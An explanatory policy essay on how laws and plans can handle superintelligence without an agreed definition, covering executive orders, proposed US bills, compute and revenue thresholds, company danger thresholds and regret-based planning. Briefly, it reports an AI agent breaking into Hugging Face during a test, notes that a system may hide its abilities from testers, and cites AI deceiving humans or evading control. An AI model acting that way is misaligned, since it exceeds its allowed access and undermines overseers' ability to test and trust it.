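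SpaceX has gone furthest by naming a division "Super Intelligence". The division rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok, and its revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips*. Renting out computers doesn't meet anyone's definition of superintelligence, so people who warn about superintelligence now have to explain that they don't mean a business that already exists.

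Critics argue that companies benefit from talking about superintelligence. Fletcher and Khan point out that if superintelligence is always about to arrive, a company can sell each small improvement as a step towards it and put off harder questions, such as who is liable when a system does harm. Money can also depend directly on how such terms are defined. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits.

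An opinion piece in ITWeb applies the same criticism to warnings. It argues that if superintelligence seems unstoppable, people who ask about costs and evidence sound as if they are resisting progress, and the companies that claim to understand the danger become the obvious advisers on how to regulate it. It also argues that attention to superintelligence could distract from insecure products, surveillance and data centres' electricity use.

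There is some evidence against the last point. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Readers can therefore hold both concerns at once, though politicians with limited time may still not act on both.

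The usual reply to the wider charge is that many people who warn about superintelligence sell nothing that depends on it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. The actor Stephen Fry, who supports the call for a prohibition, told Hardin that there is "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence to get the benefits of AI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

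The reply doesn't cover everyone. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. Campaign groups need donations and attention, which gives them reason to make the danger sound large. But the charge is a much better explanation of why a company would promise superintelligence than of why someone would try to ban it, since a ban would stop companies from selling it.

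## How can laws and plans deal with abilities that nobody can specify?

Laws can regulate things people can already measure, such as the amount of computation used to train a system, and planners can prefer policies that would work tolerably well however capable AI becomes. Neither approach requires a definition of superintelligence, but both can fail in the cases that worry people most. Several politicians and campaigners have tried to define superintelligence anyway, and a system that meets one of their definitions may not meet another.

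### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A week earlier he had complained that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, gives the new term "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. In a federal report, the term therefore includes both a program that recommends films and a system that outperforms every scientist.

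The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. The proposal must reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section, where AI systems "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". That passage doesn't compare AI with people, so a definition based on it might not require a system to outperform any person at any task.

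By 4 December, no definition seems to have been public, and nobody seems to have reported that the adviser had submitted one. He may still have met the deadline, since Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the order leaves open whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute, and the order puts no obligations on companies. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term compulsory. Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*, a Tamil news report, explains that the commission had proposed no such rule and that the order doesn't bind it.

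Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. It says that every company that trains and deploys "frontier models", the most advanced models of the day, should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to oversee it all. These measures apply whether or not a model is better than people. The accord is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, although the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

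The word "superintelligence" seems equally loose in diplomacy. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune.

### Definitions that compare AI with people

Exactly a year before Trump's order, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill with a much narrower definition, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under it, an artificial superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

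- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

A system can meet the middle condition by only matching people, so the bill's "superintelligence" could be what most researchers call AGI. The definition also matters less than it seems to, because companies' duties depend on how much computation they use. A company that trains a system with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a government testing programme and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Companies that didn't comply would have to pay at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would use the definition when advising Congress on how close the tested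 systems were to superintelligence.

A definition has to be much more exact if breaking the law can send someone to prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposed ban, covers any system that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system able to disempower humanity. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. Present models already match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could have argued that the ban applied to products millions of people use.

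The sponsors used a stricter definition when they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as requiring AI to exceed human performance "across most domains", or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceed" raises the threshold from AGI to something above it. But the new wording still doesn't specify which humans AI must exceed, by how much, or how to count domains. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a company's lawyers would argue that this one is too vague.

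The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. This makes the ban less dependent on comparing whole minds, but some of these characteristics are very broad. The ability to deceive humans, for example, includes a poker program's ability to bluff.

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a draft treaty. Article II defines ASI as an AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The definition doesn't depend on how many domains the AI excels in. It describes exactly what its supporters fear, but nobody can safely test whether an AI meets it.

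### One system, three verdicts

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 operations to train a system that answers questions better than the best human experts in most fields, from tax law to chemistry. The system stops after every answer and can't change its own program or disempower anyone.

| Text | What makes a system superintelligent | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | It meets the existing legal definition of AI | Yes | Agencies call it "SI" |
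| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | It has all three characteristics | No, because it has only one | The company still has to take part in testing, because of the computation it used |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September wording | It exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Yes | Nobody may develop or deploy it |

The "no" in the middle row may soon change. An engineer might need only an afternoon to write a program that feeds the system's answers back to it as new questions, so that it can work alone for days. If the engineer also lets the system edit that program, the system arguably has all three characteristics. The answer in that row would then depend on whether something that takes an afternoon can be done "easily".

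Under the draft treaty, the system isn't an ASI, since by assumption it couldn't destroy humanity. In reality, the company would have to prove this to inspectors who couldn't test the claim. The treaty avoids this problem by requiring everyone to presume that anyone who develops AI without the treaty agency's permission and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build ASI. Article I in *If Anyone Builds It* also forbids work that "materially" advances towards ASI, and the stated reason is uncertainty about when further progress would produce it. In practice, inspectors would check whether developers had stayed within the limits and would hardly need the definition of ASI.

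### Counting computation and money

Laws can use proxy thresholds, which are measurable quantities that stand in for a capability regulators can't measure. The best-known is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it doesn't need to define human-level ability. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

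Training computation is a convenient proxy because a company has to plan it in advance, so regulators can know before a model exists that it will cross the threshold. Nobody has to agree on a test of intelligence, either. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium above a certain amount of computation, borrowing from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

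The threshold becomes less effective over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, the last of which is below the European figure. Companies can also make a model more capable after its main training by giving it tools or more time to reason. And the threshold can catch models that aren't dangerous, because training a large model badly takes as much computation as training it well. The European Commission can change the figure, designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and consider a company's argument that its large model poses none.

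Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new threshold too, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it, so any revision could take months or fail. A regulator who could change the threshold without Congress would be faster, but companies would have less warning of which rules applied to them.

Some laws set thresholds by revenue instead. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is easy to verify, and the limit spares small companies paperwork they can't afford. But a company's revenue last year is poor evidence of what its next model can do. In 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build superintelligence safely, at $32 billion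 before it had sold anything.

A proposed federal law shows how poorly such limits can match the danger. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down powerful AI systems. It would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The law would therefore not cover a model in its first month on sale, because the model would have earned nothing in the previous year.

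The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was using a model OpenAI hadn't released, and the breach began during a test. The bill might not have covered this breach, because it applies only to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing.

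### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies have written rules that depend on what a system could help someone do. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework had a "High" level for systems that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level for those that could open new ones. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

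Thresholds like these fit jagged ability much better than any definition of superintelligence, because a system can cross one without being good at anything else. Researchers don't have to agree on what intelligence is to test whether a system would help people make weapons. For example, they can give two groups of students a harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the system.

But a list of dangers, like any list of abilities, can leave out the ones nobody has foreseen. Tests can also miss abilities that are on the list. If testers can't get a system to design a working virus, it may lack the ability, but they may also have asked badly or the system may have hidden what it could do. A company that writes and grades its own test also has an interest in the result, which is one reason the White House accord calls for outside auditors.

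Both companies also had thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research, which would give warning of an intelligence explosion without anyone having to define its result. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement included producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. One of Anthropic's thresholds was making two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. If we ignore the different baselines, a company that went three times as fast would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

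The speed of research is hard to measure, though. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic relied on test scores, and a one-point gain may not represent the same amount of progress at every score. Anthropic's threshold avoided that problem by counting effective compute, but effective compute is only an input to AI capability. A system can also be dangerous without being good at AI research, in which case a speed threshold can be reached too late or never.

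*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in Congress. The bill would let a federal AI centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. The centre could enforce limits on inputs right away, because computers and electricity can be measured in standard units. To enforce a limit on capabilities, it would first have to choose a test, and companies would then have a reason to do no better on that test than the rules allowed.

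Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR first reported, they would grow about sixfold in that time. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, however, and could halt development before the other measures began.

### A scale that ends at human level

Governments could also use a common scale of AI ability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a trial version of one in 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine kinds of ability, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and handling objects. Each ability has its own five-level scale. The OECD placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale, with language at 3 and social interaction at 2.

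Level 5, the top of each scale, stands for full human equivalence, so a system that matched people at everything and one that vastly exceeded them would both score 5 on all nine scales. This suits the indicators' main purpose, which is to help governments work out what AI means for jobs and schools. A ministry planning teacher training needs to know whether AI can do what a teacher does, but has little need to know how far AI could surpass teachers.

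Adding a level 6 would be difficult. The existing levels describe things people can do, so experts can recognise them when a machine does them. For level 6, the OECD would have to rely on results, such as solving problems that specialists have worked on for decades. That would be easier for problem solving than for social interaction, where people might not agree that a result was better.

Even so, the nine separate scales are useful as a warning. If every score rose from 3 to 4 in two years, governments would know that AI was approaching human ability in all nine areas, including physical work. They would also see if some scores lagged behind, which a single index wouldn't show.

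### Planning without agreed probabilities

A government normally compares policies by estimating how likely each outcome is. It can't do this for superintelligence, because informed people give very different probabilities and nobody can show who is right. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called this kind of situation "deep uncertainty". It means that the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are or how to value the outcomes.

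Planners can start with policies rather than predictions. They can work out how each policy would do in a wide range of futures, then look for policies that do tolerably in all of them, even if other policies would do better in particular futures.

One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available one would have in the same future. The table shows the scores of three policies, with their regrets in brackets. Each column is a level of ability that companies could reach if nobody stopped them. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

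| Policy | AI stalls near its present level | AI passes the best experts | AI vastly exceeds everyone | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 (0) | 20 (10) | −100 (100) | 100 |
| Resilience | 8 (2) | 30 (0) | −60 (60) | 60 |
| Prohibition | 2 (8) | 5 (25) | 0 (0) | 25 |

"Resilience" means spending on things like computer security and disease surveillance, so that societies can cope with whatever AI does. If AI passes the best experts, resilience scores 30 and prohibition scores 5, so a government that chose prohibition would have a regret of 25 points, the difference between the two scores. Prohibition still has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the best choice for someone who wants to limit the size of their worst possible mistake.

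This result assumes that resilience would work poorly against a vastly superior AI and that everyone would obey the ban. If resilience scored −20 against such an AI instead of −60, its largest regret would be 20, which is lower than prohibition's. If somebody broke the ban and prohibition scored −100 in the last column, the same as having no rules, the best score in that column would be resilience's −60. Prohibition's largest regret would then rise to 40, and resilience's would fall to 2.

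Choosing by largest regret also ignores how likely each future is, so anyone can win the argument by adding a future that is terrible enough. A partial remedy is to ask how likely a vastly superior AI would have to be before the choice changed. With the original scores, and the other two futures equally likely, prohibition does better on average if that chance is above about 21%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 30% or 90% would then still agree about the policy, and they would disagree about it only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 21%.

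A plan can also change as people learn more. Under the Environment Agency's plan to protect London from flooding, the agency keeps measuring the river and the sea, and can bring decisions forward if the water rises faster than expected, so the plan doesn't rely on one forecast of sea level. A government could plan for AI in the same way, by starting with resilience and agreeing in advance that a particular event would trigger a ban. If this worked, it could have most of the benefits in the first two columns of the table and avoid most of the harm in the last.

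The trigger would have to go off after AI passed the best experts but before it vastly exceeded everyone, and unfortunately nobody has a scale that covers that range. Research speed is probably the best available substitute, because rapid acceleration would suggest that little time was left. The agreement would also have to name who takes the measurement, what they must do and how quickly. Otherwise, companies and governments would spend the remaining time arguing about whether the trigger had gone off. Even a well-designed trigger would be useless if AI crossed that range in a few weeks.

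### Resilience or prohibition?

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making societies more resilient rather than trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. They favour stronger defences against hackers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty. Most of these would be worth having even if AI stopped improving. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI system carried it out.

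Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A ban becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and it would require governments to watch anyone with enough computers to train advanced AI. If only a few approved companies may build it, those companies gain a lot of power, and a flaw in one of their systems could affect everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

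The main objection to resilience is that it relies on recovering from mistakes and learning from them. That works for fraud and probably for most cyberattacks, but not for the disaster that supporters of a ban worry about, which would leave nobody able to recover. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who accepts that will think better backups don't address the main danger.

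The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's statement puts the burden of proof on developers, because it would last at least until scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe. Similarly, a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. This helps when nobody can specify an ability, because the public doesn't have to prove how the system would cause harm. But a drug company can first test its product on a few volunteers. Nobody has an equally contained trial for superintelligence, so scientists may be unable to reach the consensus the statement requires, and the prohibition could become permanent.

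Supporters can answer that the rule should work this way. If nobody can find a way to show that a system is safe, that is a reason not to build it. This answer is strong for a system that could kill everyone, but the ban would also cover systems that would have turned out to be safe and very useful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank, calls a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar replies that his bill wouldn't pause all AI, and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. People would lose the breakthroughs that need a system above the limit, and nobody knows how many do.

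Enforcement is the other difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with extensive verification because the two countries don't trust each other. In the conference version, Scher and colleagues (2026) believe this would be enough to prevent artificial superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but they concede that new capabilities or methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist. Compute limits weaken as better algorithms let people build the same system with less computation, so banning research would help. But a research ban would be much harder to police than a compute limit, since a new algorithm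 can fit in an email.

Sanders and Casar's bill had poor prospects in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats have since won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so even if every Democrat backed the bill, it would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Some people who worry about superintelligence don't support the ban either. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

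Resilience is the easier policy to defend for now, because most of it is useful in every column of the table and it doesn't require two rival governments to trust each other. But it doesn't solve the problem in the last column. Anyone who thinks that column has a substantial chance of coming true should also want governments to prepare a ban they could enforce quickly, by counting the advanced chips, working out how to inspect data centres and agreeing on what would trigger the ban. This would take years, and a government that waits for proof of superintelligence before starting will probably be too late.
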